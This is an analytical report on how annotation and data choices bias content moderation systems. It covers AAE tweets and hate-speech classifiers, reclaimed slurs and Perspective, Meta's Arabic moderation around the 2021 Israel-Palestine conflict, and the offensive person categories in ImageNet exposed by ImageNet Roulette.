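But besides the dialect or race, workers in the two primed groups were told that certain words are usually less toxic when a minority uses them. Their instructions gave the n-word with the "-a" ending and the suffix "-ass" as examples considered harmless in AAE. Some workers may simply have applied this rule. That would still be useful to anyone writing guidelines, but it would be weaker evidence that the original annotators had misunderstood the tweets. Sap and colleagues add that workers may have wanted to avoid seeming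 prejudiced.

About 75% of the workers were white, so the results may not hold for a different mix of people. The published results also cover only AAE tweets. If the extra information made workers more lenient about all tweets, the gap between dialects might have stayed the same. The researchers showed that the labels changed, but they didn't train a classifier on the new ratings to test whether a filter would change too.

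### Which annotators rate AAE as offensive?

Sap's follow-up, *Annotators with Attitudes* (2021), did not support the obvious explanation that white annotators misjudge Black speech. In one study, 641 people rated the same 15 posts, five of which were in AAE without swear words. Black and white participants did not differ reliably in how offensive they found the AAE posts. In another, 173 people rated 571 posts, many containing swear words or slurs. Two white conservatives, two white liberals and two Black annotators rated each post, and the annotators' race again made no clear difference to the ratings of AAE.

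Annotators' politics and values mattered more. In the larger set of posts, conservative annotators and those with more traditional values rated posts in African American English (AAE) as more offensive. Annotators who scored high on a scale of racist beliefs were somewhat more likely to call AAE posts racist and less likely to find anti-Black posts offensive. A filter trained on their labels would tend to flag too many posts by Black users and miss racist posts about them.

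I wouldn't read too much into the lack of a racial difference, because the studies included roughly 80 and 35 Black participants, and many Black Americans don't speak AAE. Still, it suggests that hiring more Black annotators may not be enough if nobody asks whether they know the dialect.

### Annotators or sampling?

The classifiers' errors do not by themselves show that annotators were biased. Sap and colleagues reported that one classifier wrongly flagged 46.3% of non-offensive AAE tweets, but they counted a tweet as non-offensive if the annotators had labelled it so. These errors were therefore tweets that the classifier flagged and the annotators had not. The test could not detect harmless tweets that both had labelled offensive.

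The accuracy figures suggest that the classifier went wrong because it had seen few harmless examples of AAE. It misjudged 5.7% of all AAE tweets in the test but 46.3% of the non-offensive ones, so the non-offensive ones made up at most 0.057 / 0.463, or about 12%, of the total. At least 88% must have been labeled "offensive", compared with 77% of the dataset as a whole. A classifier trained on such data will tend to treat the dialect itself as a warning sign, much as Perspective did with the word "gay".

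That 88% could have come from harsh annotators or from how the tweets were collected. The Davidson dataset began with a search for about 1,000 terms from Hatebase, an online list of hate-speech vocabulary. According to Davidson and colleagues, some terms associated with AAE were much more common on Twitter than others on the list, so the search returned too many AAE tweets containing them. Founta's team started with a random sample but added negative-sounding tweets that contained Hatebase terms.

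Perspective's scores support the sampling explanation. In December 2018, Sap and colleagues found that its toxicity scores correlated with AAE at 0.31 on the Davidson dataset and 0.45 on the Founta dataset, but at only 0.06 on 100,000 random tweets. Perspective was the same in each case, so most of the difference came from the choice of tweets. The low correlation on random tweets doesn't show that Perspective is unbiased, though, because AAE tweets and high scores are both uncommon in a random sample. That keeps the correlation low even if Perspective scores some AAE tweets far too high.

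Changing the annotators also did not remove the gap. Feminist and anti-racism activists labelled the Waseem dataset, which drew on the same search as the earlier Waseem and Hovy dataset. The classifier trained on the activists' labels still flagged Black-aligned tweets for sexism about twice as often as white-aligned tweets. Davidson and colleagues suggest that activists may share other annotators' biases. The shared search terms could explain the gap equally well.

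Inferring dialect from vocabulary creates another problem. If the same swear word makes the Blodgett model more likely to classify a text as AAE and annotators more likely to label it abusive, inferred dialect and abuse labels will be correlated even if annotators apply one standard to everybody. Davidson and colleagues acknowledge that this may have contributed to their results.

Comparisons on unlabelled tweets also require assuming that the average AAE tweet is no more toxic than the average tweet in another dialect. Sap and colleagues state this assumption and say that checking it would require a deep understanding of each community's norms. Davidson and colleagues cannot rule out real differences between their two groups of tweets. Without labels, a higher flagging rate could reflect more errors, more swearing or both.

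### How much of it is swearing?

Harris, Halevy and colleagues (2022), in *Exploring the Role of Grammar and Word Choice in Bias*, tried to separate the effects of vocabulary and grammar. They trained one language model on the Davidson dataset and another on part of the Founta dataset, and ran both on 50,000 tweets that were very likely to be in AAE. They then replaced the swear words in about 6,000 tweets with milder synonyms, such as "butt" for "ass", and classified those tweets again.

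| | Before replacement | After replacement |
|---|---|---|
| Davidson dataset: offensive | 96.2% | 64.1% |
| Davidson dataset: hate speech | 2.5% | 1.9% |
| Founta dataset: abusive | 67.8% | 51.0% |
| Founta dataset: hate speech | 27.9% | 5.5% |

Swear words clearly matter, but more than half of the reworded tweets still counted as harmful with either model. Some of that is due to imperfect editing, since only 78% of the 50 reworded tweets the researchers checked had lost all their swear words and kept their meaning. In *[Re] Exploring the Role of Grammar and Word Choice in Bias*, Bose, Pandey and Fund broadly confirmed the effect of swear words but found that its size depended on how they chose the replacements.

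Grammar seemed to make little difference. The model trained on the Davidson dataset labeled 28.5% of all the AAE tweets offensive, and 25% to 29% of those with particular features of AAE grammar, such as "he be" for a habitual action. Harris and colleagues did not compare these tweets with equivalents in standard English. They also did not reword any white-aligned tweets, so we cannot tell from their experiment how much of the gap between dialects comes from swearing.

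Even a precise figure would not settle the main disagreement, which is about what the label should record. Suppose annotators marked every tweet containing "ass" as offensive, whoever wrote it. Their labels would be right if the label should record whether a tweet contains a swear word, but often wrong if it should record whether the author was insulting anyone. In that case, they would be wrong more often for tweets in AAE, where the word commonly adds emphasis.

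### When the meaning depends on the speaker

Some LGBTQ people trade mock insults to cope with hostility. Dias Oliva, Antonialli and Gomes (2021), in *Fighting Hate Speech, Silencing Drag Queens?*, used Perspective to score the toxicity of tweets by prominent American drag queens. It rated a significant number of their accounts as more toxic than those of white nationalists. When the researchers read the tweets, they found that Perspective had failed to recognise words whose meaning changes in LGBTQ speech.

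The comparison mixes two problems. Perspective's definition of toxicity covered rude and disrespectful language, so a politely worded racist tweet could get a low score without any annotator making a mistake. This makes the score a poor proxy for hatred. The high scores for friendly insults are better evidence of a fault, though the study could not show whether the fault came from the labels, the choice of training comments or the lack of context.

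*HateCheck* (Röttger, Vidgen and colleagues, 2020) provides a more controlled test using reclaimed slurs. The researchers wrote thousands of short test sentences, including 81 harmless uses of reclaimed slurs, and had trained annotators confirm whether each sentence was hateful. They ran the 81 sentences through two commercial services, Perspective and Two Hat's SiftNinja, and two research models of the same design, one trained on the Davidson dataset and the other on the Founta dataset. The table shows the share of these sentences that each system correctly left unflagged.

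| Reclaimed word | Sentences | Davidson model | Founta model | Perspective | SiftNinja |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| n-word ("-a" ending) | 19 | 89.5% | 0% | 0% | 0% |
| Two anti-gay slurs | 32 | 0% | 6.2% | 0% | 0% |
| "queer" | 15 | 0% | 73.3% | 80% | 0% |
| "bitch" | 15 | 100% | 93.3% | 73.3% | 100% |
| All | 81 | 39.5% | 33.3% | 28.4% | 18.5% |

Röttger and colleagues tested Perspective using its score for attacks on identity rather than its toxicity score, and counted anything above 50% as hateful. On that measure, Perspective correctly passed 98% of harmless sentences with ordinary swearing, so its errors on slurs were not part of a general tendency to flag swearing.

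The research models' results for the n-word show how much the training data matters. The datasets' label categories may explain part of the difference between the models. Röttger and colleagues treated the Davidson dataset's "offensive" tweets as not hateful, so tweets with the n-word that annotators had marked "offensive" became training examples of non-hateful speech. In the Founta dataset, Sap and colleagues found that the "-a" forms of the word were the strongest single-word predictors of the "hateful" label. But the datasets also differ in their tweets, guidelines and annotators, so comparing the models cannot isolate the effect of the annotators' judgement. The type of model matters too, since the simpler classifier that Davidson and colleagues trained on the Davidson dataset often classified tweets with the n-word as hate speech.

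Chance, Pattichis and colleagues (2026), in *IYKYK (But AI Doesn't)*, question HateCheck's assumption that each sentence has one right answer. They asked members of Black, LGBTQ and women's communities to judge 100 posts for each of three words: the n-word, an anti-gay slur and "bitch". Annotators said whether a moderation system should report each post as hate speech, first supposing that the author belonged to the community and then that the author did not.

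People from the same community often disagreed. The researchers measured agreement with Krippendorff's alpha, where 1 is perfect agreement and 0 is the level expected by chance. When annotators assumed the author belonged to the community, agreement on whether to report the post was between 0.17 and 0.20. Agreement never exceeded 0.33, even on whether the word was derogatory. Interviews suggested that people's histories with the words shaped their answers.

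Chance and colleagues then compared the judgements with Perspective's identity-attack scores. For each post, they calculated the absolute difference between the score and the share of annotators who wanted the post reported, then averaged these differences across posts. A lower average means closer agreement.

| Word | Author supposed to be in the community | Author supposed to be outside it |
|---|---|---|
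| n-word | 0.42 | 0.14 |
| Anti-gay slur | 0.31 | 0.30 |
| "bitch" | 0.18 | 0.22 |

Perspective treated posts containing the n-word much as annotators wanted it to treat such posts from outsiders. It gave no post with the word a score below 0.40. The difference was negligible for the anti-gay slur and slightly reversed for "bitch". The researchers recruited annotators through AI organisations, and only 21 people completed the task. The figures are therefore a rough guide, and the researchers do not claim that they generalise.

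The disagreement matters for the question of blame because Perspective received only the text. If a sentence is friendly from one author and hateful from another, a filter that receives only the text must give both the same score, however good its labels are. It would also be unsafe to design the filter to treat the author as Black. The percentages from Davidson and colleagues imply that their collection held about 25,000 Black-aligned tweets with the "-a" form of the n-word and about 22,000 white-aligned ones. The counts are close because the collection had far more white-aligned tweets overall.

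### What outsiders know about live filters

Nearly all the evidence on deployed systems concerns Perspective. It gave high toxicity scores to harmless AAE phrases, drag queens' tweets and reclaimed slurs, and those results hold whether or not annotators caused them. Biased labels are a plausible cause because, as Sap and colleagues note, the crowd workers who labelled Perspective's training data saw the text without information about the author. But outsiders could not retrain Perspective to test this explanation.

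*Annotators with Attitudes* tested this less directly by checking whose ratings Perspective's scores resembled most. On AAE posts, the scores followed white annotators' ratings of racism slightly more closely than Black annotators' ratings, but the difference in correlation was only 0.08 and could be due to chance (p = 0.07). The pattern was clearer for views on correct English, where the scores followed the ratings of people with strict views more closely, with a difference of 0.14. On anti-Black posts, the scores had a correlation of 0.29 with the ratings of people who scored high on racist beliefs and 0.17 with those of people who scored low, a difference that also fell just short of statistical significance. The paper calls this a pilot study, and a resemblance between scores and ratings cannot show who labelled the training data, because a model that had only learned to react to certain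 words could produce it too.

Much less is known about the social networks' own filters. The research classifiers were trained on tweets, but they were not Twitter's own. Harris and colleagues note that Twitter did not disclose how it identified hate speech, or even whether software, human moderators or both reviewed a given tweet. They write that the most relevant test would be to repeat their study with a model trained on Twitter's real decisions, which would require access to the company's internal data.

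## Did moderators' mistakes train Meta's Arabic filter to over-remove posts?

Moderators' mistakes probably did train the filter to over-remove posts to some extent, but nobody has published a measurement of how much. In 2021 Meta gave internal data to BSR (Business for Social Responsibility), a consultancy it had hired to review its moderation during that May's violence in Israel and the Palestinian territories. BSR found that Meta had wrongly removed more Arabic than Hebrew content per user. It thought the Arabic classifier had likely repeated the mistakes of human reviewers who misunderstood Palestinian posts. BSR also found several causes unrelated to labels, some of which may have mattered more.

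### The complaints

In spring 2021 Palestinians protested against the planned eviction of families from Sheikh Jarrah, in East Jerusalem. Israeli police raided the Al-Aqsa Mosque, Hamas fired rockets at Israel, and an eleven-day war followed. Many people who posted about these events in Arabic complained that Facebook and Instagram were deleting their posts and restricting their accounts. *Who Should Set the Standards?* (Magdy, Mubarak and Salminen, 2025) reports that protesters gave Facebook's app so many one-star reviews that its rating in Google's store fell from 4.0 to 2.3 in less than a month. Some users wrote Arabic in an ancient style without dots, which Facebook's software could not read.

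Facebook knew before the war that its Arabic moderation was poor, according to internal documents disclosed by former employee Frances Haugen and described in MPR News' *Facebook's language gaps weaken screening of hate, terrorism* (2021). Most of the Arabic moderators were Moroccan and struggled with the language's thirty or so dialects. According to Middle East Eye's *Facebook's Arabic language gaps leading to content suppression*, many had falsely claimed to understand all of them.

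Both outlets report that moderators wrongly flagged Arabic posts as terrorist content "77 percent of the time", but neither says what that is a percentage of. If 77% of the posts they flagged were harmless, a classifier trained on those decisions would have learned from mostly mislabeled examples of terrorist content. According to the documents, nearly half of the Arabic removals that users appealed were mistakes. The error rate for all Arabic removals may differ, since people are more likely to appeal when they think the decision was wrong.

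### One wrong decision

On 10 May 2021 a Facebook user in Egypt shared a news post from Al Jazeera's Arabic page and added one word, "Ooh". The news post described an ultimatum from Hamas's military wing telling Israel to withdraw its soldiers from Al-Aqsa and Sheikh Jarrah. Someone reported the user's post as terrorism, and an Arabic-speaking moderator in North Africa removed it. When the user appealed, a routing error sent the case to a reviewer in Southeast Asia who spoke no Arabic but had a machine translation. That reviewer upheld the removal.

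Facebook restored the post only after the Oversight Board, which rules on appeals against the company's moderation decisions, chose to hear the case. Al Jazeera's original post stayed up throughout. The Board's *Shared Al Jazeera post* (2021) found the removal wrong but understandable. Under the rules at the time, moderators had to treat a quotation from a banned group's member as support unless the user explicitly stated another purpose. This rule and the time pressure may explain the first moderator's decision better than any difficulty with Arabic.

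Facebook could not explain either decision, because it did not require moderators to record their reasons. If a removal with no recorded reason becomes a training label, nobody can later tell whether the reviewer misread the dialect, applied a strict rule or clicked the wrong button.

The Board asked for an independent review of whether Facebook moderated Arabic and Hebrew content without bias, including when it used automation. BSR worked on the review from September 2021 to April 2022. According to The Intercept, Meta had promised to release it in the first quarter of 2022, but it did not appear until September of that year.

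### How a mistake becomes a pattern

The explanation in BSR's *Human Rights Due Diligence of Meta's Impacts in Israel and Palestine in May 2021* (2022) involves four steps:

1. A reviewer who does not know Palestinian Arabic, or the local context, wrongly decides that a post breaks the rules.
2. The decision enters the training data as a label.
3. The classifier learns to associate the wording of such posts with violations.
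4. It flags other harmless posts with similar wording.

The errors could then compound. If flagged posts go to reviewers with the same gaps in their knowledge, some will confirm the classifier's mistakes, and their decisions will become new labels. BSR did not describe this last step, but it would follow from Meta's own account that reviewers train its technology as they work.

Appeals can correct some of the labels, but BSR found that users who did not appeal a wrong removal kept the resulting strike on their account, and the wrong label presumably stayed in the data too. Appeals also often fail. Magdy and colleagues collected 448 deleted posts from Arab users, who had appealed in about two-thirds of the cases. Facebook lifted the restriction in only 16 cases.

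BSR gave two reasons why the classifier was likely less accurate for Palestinian Arabic. The training data "likely reproduces the errors of human reviewers", and the dialect is less common than others and so under-represented. BSR did not estimate how much each reason contributed. Elsewhere in the review, it listed higher classifier error rates for Palestinian Arabic only as a possible cause of wrongful removals, one that Meta "should investigate further". It was equally tentative about whether Meta had sent posts to reviewers who didn't understand the dialect.

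This explanation belongs in the middle evidence grade, for claims made by someone with inside access, but it is a weak example. BSR saw internal data and interviewed Meta's staff, but it published no error rates for the classifier and reported no audit of its training labels. Meta also said that publishing the review did not mean it accepted the findings. Only Meta could run a proper test, which would have speakers of Palestinian Arabic relabel a sample of the training posts, then retrain the classifier and see whether it wrongly flagged fewer posts.

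### What BSR could not measure

BSR had no data on how many posts in each language actually broke the rules, so it could not calculate each language's false positive rate. It could identify individual mistakes and compare their number with the number of Arabic and Hebrew speakers.

A higher number of wrongful removals per user is a real harm, but it does not by itself show that the Arabic classifier was worse. Suppose that Palestinian users each write 20 harmless posts about the fighting, Israeli users each write 10, and Meta wrongly removes 5% of these posts in each language. The average Palestinian user loses one post and the average Israeli user loses half a post, even though the system is equally accurate for both.

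BSR also judged Meta's data too unreliable for detailed publication, so readers cannot check how large the gap was.

### Causes unrelated to labels

Meta had a classifier for hostile speech in Arabic but not in Hebrew, so its software flagged potentially violating Arabic posts at a much higher rate than Hebrew ones. Perfect training labels would have reduced mistakes among the flagged Arabic posts, but they would not have removed this difference.

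The terrorism rules also affected Palestinians more than Israelis. Meta bans support for people and groups on a list that draws partly on American terrorist designations, which focus disproportionately on Muslims. Hamas is on the list and also governs Gaza, and the rules made no exception for praising it as a government. Palestinians were therefore more likely to break the rules while discussing their own politics, and the penalties were especially severe. A reviewer who removed such a post might have applied the policy correctly, and the classifier would learn to remove similar posts without any labelling mistake.

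Meta also had too few Arabic- and Hebrew-speaking reviewers to handle the number of cases, which rose to as much as ten times the usual level on peak days. It had lost Hebrew-speaking staff and contractors in the weeks before the crisis.

The best-known error occurred in a manual update to a list of blocked hashtags and did not involve machine learning. An employee of a Meta contractor was working from a US Treasury list that included the Al Aqsa Brigade, an armed group, and added #AlAqsa, which people were using for the mosque. Instagram then stopped showing the hashtag in search results. Two technical faults had already limited the reach of Instagram stories around the world on 5 and 6 May. Meta also reduced the visibility of all repeatedly reshared posts in the region to lower the risk of violence. Users could have mistaken any of these for a biased filter.

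Palestinian and international groups thought BSR had missed an important cause. In a joint statement, Human Rights Watch, the Palestinian digital-rights group 7amleh and dozens of others wrote that Israel's cyber unit sends Meta tens of thousands of removal requests a year and that Meta had historically complied with about 90%. If Meta also used those removals as training labels, the classifier would have learned the Israeli government's judgements, but there is no public evidence that this happened. The groups also rejected BSR's conclusion that the bias was unintentional, arguing that it became intentional once Meta had known about it for years without taking appropriate action.

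### Errors in the other direction

Meta wrongly removed posts by Israelis and wrongly restricted some of their accounts. It also left up a lot that it should have removed, including incitement against Israelis and praise of Hamas that BSR found still online. BSR concluded that Meta missed more violating content in Hebrew than in Arabic, largely because it had no Hebrew classifier and had lost staff. People BSR interviewed described right-wing Israelis using WhatsApp to organise attacks on Arab and Jewish Israelis.

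Organisations that monitor antisemitism had also recorded clear violations that Meta missed. BSR could not verify their data, but it thought moderators lacked the necessary cultural knowledge and that Meta's policy staff did not cover enough languages. Meta labelled hate speech by severity rather than by target, so it could not tell whether antisemitic posts had increased that May.

The Arabic filter also missed posts it should have removed. A system that misunderstands a dialect can both remove harmless posts and overlook threats in the same language, so making it more lenient would address only the wrongful removals.

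### Did the removed posts break the rules?

Magdy and colleagues collected 448 posts that Facebook had deleted, 82% of them about the conflict. Ten Arab annotators judged each post against an Arabic summary of Facebook's rules, without knowing that the posts came from Facebook or had been deleted.

| Annotators' judgement | Share of posts |
|---|---|
| At least seven of ten found no violation | 53% |
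| Four to six found a violation | 15% |
| At least seven of ten found a violation | 33% |

All ten found no violation in 28% of the posts. Across all 4,480 individual judgements, 59.4% found none.

The sample doesn't show that Facebook was wrong in more than half of its Arabic removals, because the researchers recruited people through one researcher's Facebook followers and asked them for posts that Facebook had removed. Of the participants, 93% considered Facebook "highly biased". The researchers disclosed that two of the three sympathise with the Palestinians. They did not ask non-Arab annotators to judge the same posts, so the disagreement might have little to do with culture.

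Annotators tended to agree with Facebook about posts attacking Jews, LGBTQ people or religious groups. They disagreed mostly about posts supporting Palestinians and armed groups such as Hamas. For example, they did not object to a prayer for Ahmed Yassin, the founder of Hamas, but Facebook's rules prohibited praise for people involved in terrorism. That looks like a disagreement about what counts as praise, which would arise in any dialect. Misreading more likely explains the case of a post urging Muslim women to seek education, which the researchers suspect Facebook's software mistook for hate speech against women.

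The study was not designed to test the dialect explanation. Only 4% of the posts came from people in Palestine, compared with 44% from Egypt, and the researchers did not match annotators to the dialects of the posts. Annotators agreed only moderately (a kappa of 0.52), so even people who knew Arabic did not always label posts the same way. A direct test would ask people who know Palestinian Arabic and people who know only other dialects to label the same Palestinian posts under the same rules. It would resemble the experiment in which annotators rated African American English more leniently after learning about the dialect.

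### What Meta changed

BSR made 21 recommendations. Meta (2022) agreed to implement ten and parts of four more, said it would study six, and rejected one. By the time the review came out, Meta had launched a Hebrew classifier and had begun requiring its own specialists to approve new blocklist terms.

BSR also suggested that Meta consider a "dialect-specific Arabic classifier". This could mean a filter trained to judge harmful posts in one dialect, but Meta was experimenting with a model that would identify a post's dialect so that the company could send it to a suitable reviewer. Meta (2023) marked the recommendation as complete, saying it had analysed the idea and would add dialect recognition to its systems. That was fair, because BSR had asked only for an assessment, but the update announced no separate filter for judging Palestinian Arabic.

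Meta took longer to start routing Arabic posts to reviewers by dialect. After examining two years of data, it concluded that this would make decisions about "high severity" content more precise, but it was still working on the system in September 2024 (Meta, 2024). A month later, a group of civil-society organisations complained in ARTICLE 19's *Israel and Palestine* (2024) that Meta had done too little about BSR's findings. Meta (2025) reports that the system started in November 2024, three and a half years after the crisis. It detects the dialect of an Arabic post and gives priority to the moderators most likely to understand it.

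Dialect routing should improve the labels at the first step of the loop, because it gives posts to better-informed reviewers. The classifier won't benefit until Meta retrains it on those labels, and even then it may repeat old errors if the old decisions remain in the data. Meta's description of the routing system doesn't mention relabelling or retraining. Some removals that were correct when they were made would also be wrong under Meta's newer rules, because in January 2024 it replaced its ban on "praise" of dangerous groups with a narrower ban on "glorification", and it has since allowed more political discussion of them.

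In December 2025 Meta published its final update, which counts 16 recommendations as fully implemented. Four of those are things that Meta said it was already doing in 2022, which it had previously counted separately. One recommendation, on publishing figures for government requests, remains in progress. Meta closed the other four without further action:

- giving users more specific reasons for penalties
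- publishing the internal guidance that moderators use
- tracking hate speech by the group it targets
- funding research on counter-terrorism law and social media.

Publishing the guidance would have helped outsiders tell a reviewer's mistake from a strict rule. Tracking hate speech by target would have given Meta the figures BSR found it lacked on antisemitic and anti-Arab posts.

### Have the errors fallen?

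Meta says it expects dialect routing to reduce errors, but its final update gives no error rates from before or after the launch. BSR had also asked Meta to assess how accurately it enforced the terrorism rules in Arabic. Meta replied that it already had a "robust accuracy program" but gave no accuracy figures.

Meta's new routing was not ready when the next war began with the Hamas attack of 7 October 2023. *Inside Meta, Debate Over What's Fair in Suppressing Comments* (Schechner, Horwitz and Purnell, The Wall Street Journal, 2023) reported that Meta's tools had struggled with Palestinian Arabic and in some cases lacked enough Hebrew data to work well. After the attack, according to Ynet's *Meta struggles to police rules amid Israel-Gaza war*, Meta lowered its threshold for acting on offensive comments from 80% to 40% in the region, and then to 25% for the Palestinian territories alone.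 A harmless comment that scored 30% would then have been caught if it came from the Palestinian territories but not if it came from Israel. Meta said it set the lower Palestinian threshold because more Palestinian comments broke its rules. If the classifier tended to score Palestinian Arabic too high, that threshold would have been more harmful.

Complaints have continued. 7amleh's *New Research Reveals Systematic Suppression of Palestinian Digital Content Across Meta Platforms* (2026) covers a study of 3,520 cases from 2021 to 2025. According to Mondoweiss' *Power & Pushback* (2026), the terrorism policy was the main reason for moderation both before and after October 2023, and in almost 70% of cases Meta did not clearly tell users which rule they had broken. 7amleh is still asking for better Arabic moderation. But people submitted these cases as complaints, so the study cannot show what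 share of Meta's decisions were wrong or whether that share has changed.

Even a fall in wrongful removals would be hard to interpret. In January 2025, two months after the routing system started, Meta began relying more on user reports and less on proactive enforcement against hateful content, according to The Jerusalem Post's *Meta rejects claims 2025 policy changes fueled rise in antisemitic content*. Wrongful removals might fall only because the filters act less often. Meta could separate this effect from any improvement in the classifiers by running the old and new versions on the same Palestinian posts, at the same threshold, and having people who know the dialect judge the results.

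## How did slurs become labels for photographs of people?

ImageNet's builders took the categories for their collection of 14 million labelled photographs from a dictionary that contained insults. They collected pictures for those words too, and paid crowd workers to confirm that each picture matched its word. In September 2019, a website that applied the resulting labels to visitors' selfies made the problem widely known. Two critics of ImageNet had built the site to expose the labels, but it also caused the clearest harm. ImageNet's own team had already blocked most downloads by that September and was reviewing the categories.

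### From a dictionary to a photograph

Researchers at Princeton and Stanford built ImageNet in 2009 to help software recognise objects. Yang, Qinami and colleagues (2019), in *Towards Fairer Datasets*, describe how they did it:

1. They took their categories from WordNet, a database of English words that psychologists and linguists at Princeton began in 1985. WordNet groups synonyms into sets, one for each meaning, and arranges the sets in a hierarchy, so that a coffee table is a kind of table.
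2. Their software looked up each set of words on several image search engines. Search engines then relied mostly on the captions and tags that came with a picture, and only about 10% of the results were right.
3. Crowd workers checked the results. A worker saw one category, its definition and a page of candidate pictures, and clicked on every picture that showed the thing described. A picture entered ImageNet once enough workers had agreed on it.

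More than 50,000 workers took part, and the team collected over 160 million candidate pictures. The finished collection had 21,841 categories, including 2,832 for kinds of people.

This method works well for Burmese cats, but WordNet also has entries for slurs and for judgements such as "loser" and "wrongdoer", because a dictionary has to record how people use words. ImageNet's builders removed every set whose definition included the word "offensive", "derogatory", "pejorative" or "slur". This left in offensive sets whose definitions had none of those words, and other sets that contained an offensive synonym.

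The workers did not catch the rest when they checked the pictures. Yang and colleagues point out that people tend to say yes when asked whether a picture shows a particular thing. ImageNet's software required more agreement among workers for difficult categories, but there were so many candidate pictures that some were likely to pass anyway. Search engines also favoured the most distinctive pictures, so the results for "Bahamian" mostly showed people in traditional costumes that Bahamians wear only on special occasions.

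Crawford and Paglen report in *Excavating AI* that ImageNet labelled a pregnant woman asleep on a plane "snob", a child in sunglasses "failure, loser", and a smiling woman in a bikini with several insults for a promiscuous woman. It also had separate categories for assistant professors and associate professors, although a person's face doesn't show their academic rank.

The main fault was a bad set of categories, which more careful annotation could not have fixed. The workers had not chosen the word "loser", and their task gave them no way to reject a category, except perhaps by clicking no pictures. They did help decide which pictures went under the word, and their prejudices, which some news reports blamed, may have affected those choices.

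### ImageNet Roulette

Kate Crawford, an AI researcher, and Trevor Paglen, an artist, created ImageNet Roulette to show people these categories. When a visitor uploaded a photograph, the site detected any faces in it, passed them to a model trained only on ImageNet's person categories, and returned the photograph with a label for each face. Fortune (2019) put the number of possible labels at 2,500.

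The site had been online for a few months when an exhibition in Milan brought it wide attention. The New Daily's *‘Nerd’, ‘non-smoker’, ‘wrongdoer’* (2019), a reprinted New York Times report, says that at one point the site was producing more than 100,000 labels an hour. Many were wrong but harmless, such as "draftsman" for an NBC News reporter. BuzzFeed News' *Here's How That Weird Face App Everyone Is Using Works* called most of the output gibberish.

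Other labels were insulting. Tabong Kima, a 24-year-old African American man, uploaded a photograph of himself smiling and got the labels "wrongdoer" and "offender". According to Silicon Republic, the journalist Julia Carrie Wong, who has Chinese ancestry, got two slurs for Asian people. *Leading online database to remove 600,000 images* (Ruiz, 2019) quotes a Black user who got only racial terms, whatever picture they uploaded.

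Small changes in a person's appearance could also change the label. *How AI Selfie App ImageNet Roulette Took the Internet by Storm* (Gat, 2019) describes an artist whose first photograph got several synonyms for "nerd". When he took off his glasses, the label became "rape suspect", and when he rearranged his hair and smiled, it became "first offender". A face doesn't show whether someone is a criminal suspect, so the model was presumably reacting to incidental features of the photographs.

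The training labels explain why the site could produce slurs, because a classifier of this kind can only choose from the categories it learned. It is less clear why particular people got particular labels. Johnson wrote in *Everyday people*, a report for NBC News, that the site generally labeled white-looking people by occupation and often applied racial terms to darker-skinned people and to anyone in a dark photograph. These impressions come from results that users chose to share, and people are more likely to share a shocking label than a dull one.

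If the racial pattern was real, it could have come from the workers' choices, from the pictures that search engines returned, or from a shortage of dark-skinned people in the ordinary job categories. There is some evidence of a shortage. Yang and colleagues had crowd workers describe 100 pictures from each of 139 acceptable person categories. On average, the workers labeled only 6.2% of a category's pictures as showing dark skin, compared with 66.4% for "rapper" and 34.5% for "basketball player". The researchers did not do this for "wrongdoer" or any other category they had judged unsafe, so their figures cannot explain Kima's result.

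### How ImageNet's team judged the categories

Yang and colleagues, who included two of ImageNet's original creators, tested the person categories in two ways. They first checked whether the label itself could offend. Twelve graduate students from four countries rated each category 0 for offensive, 1 for sensitive or 2 for safe. Slurs and profanity counted as offensive. Sensitive labels were those that could offend if misapplied, including labels for race, religion and sexual orientation and any negative label, such as "thief".

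The students had instructions not to rate a category "safe" if they were in any doubt. Every row of the spreadsheet also started with a 0, so a category counted as offensive until a student changed the score.

The students judged 1,593 ImageNet categories unsafe. Ruiz reports that 438 of these were offensive and 1,155 sensitive. The sensitive ones included "orphan", "separatist" and "Zen Buddhist", so not all 1,593 were slurs. The total is high partly because the team wanted to be sure that none of the safe categories were offensive.

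The second test measured whether people could picture a category. Crowd workers rated how easily they could form a mental image of each of the 1,239 safe categories, from 1 (very hard) to 5 (very easy). The researchers mixed in 20 control questions with obvious answers, such as "skier" and "agnostic", and discarded the ratings of workers who did badly on them. They kept collecting ratings for a category until three new ones in a row fell within one standard deviation of the average of the earlier ones. Each category needed about nine ratings on average.

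The researchers counted a category as visual if its average was at least 4. "Rock star" (4.86) and "cashier" (4.20) qualified, while "bookworm" (3.77) and "hobbyist" (1.20) did not.

| | Person categories | Images |
|---|---|---|
| Before the audit | 2,832 | 1,177,284 |
| Judged safe | 1,239 | 577,244 |
| Judged safe and visual | 158 | 133,697 |

About 94% of the categories failed one of the two tests. The second test is rough, because something can be easy to imagine but impossible to recognise in a photograph. "Daughter" scored a perfect 5, perhaps because some workers were thinking of their own daughters. Workers also gave low scores to words they did not know. "Cotter", a Scottish peasant, scored 1.70, compared with 3.36 for "peasant".

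Yang and colleagues then trained a classifier on 143 of the safe categories to see whether the non-visual ones were harder to learn. It was right 63.8% of the time on the visual categories and 53.0% on the non-visual ones, a fairly small difference. It even reached 89% on "ancient", meaning a person who lived in ancient times, because many of the pictures showed ancient objects and some had no people in them. A developer who looked only at accuracy would have thought "ancient" was one of the better categories, even though the classifier hadn't learned what the label meant.

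The team also warned that a "safe" rating does not make it possible or ethical to infer the label from someone's appearance.

### Did the website cause the removal?

Yang and colleagues started work on their ImageNet audit in September 2018, according to their announcement, a year before the art project's site spread across social media. They disabled downloads of the full ImageNet in January 2019 and submitted their paper for review that August. The announcement is dated 17 September 2019, the same week the site spread. Many people remember the story as Ruiz's headline tells it, with ImageNet removing 600,000 images "after art project reveals its racist bias", but the dates don't support that account.

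Crawford and Paglen write in their essay that the pictures of people began disappearing in January, but that anyone could still download the web addresses of the originals.

The publicity may have affected when the team announced its findings, since the paper was still under review, but it did not get the categories removed quickly. ImageNet's downloads were offline for much of the following period, and the team posted a corrected version of the full collection on its website only in 2021. According to *Concept Generalization in Visual Representation Learning* (2020), the new release has 19,167 categories, 2,674 fewer than the old one. The same number of categories failed one of the two tests, although ImageNet reports that 2,702 were removed.

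### Does this count as harm from a deployed system?

ImageNet Roulette counts as deployed under the rule set out earlier, but public demonstrations are the weakest kind of case. Although Wong described the slurs as dehumanising, the site made no decisions about the people it labelled.

Its creators also expected offensive results. Peter Skomoroch, a former principal data scientist at LinkedIn, called the site "junk science" on Twitter, arguing that Crawford and Paglen had deliberately built a broken system instead of testing a real one. He was right that the site provided no evidence about commercial products, but it did accurately show what a model would learn about people from a collection that had been public for ten years.

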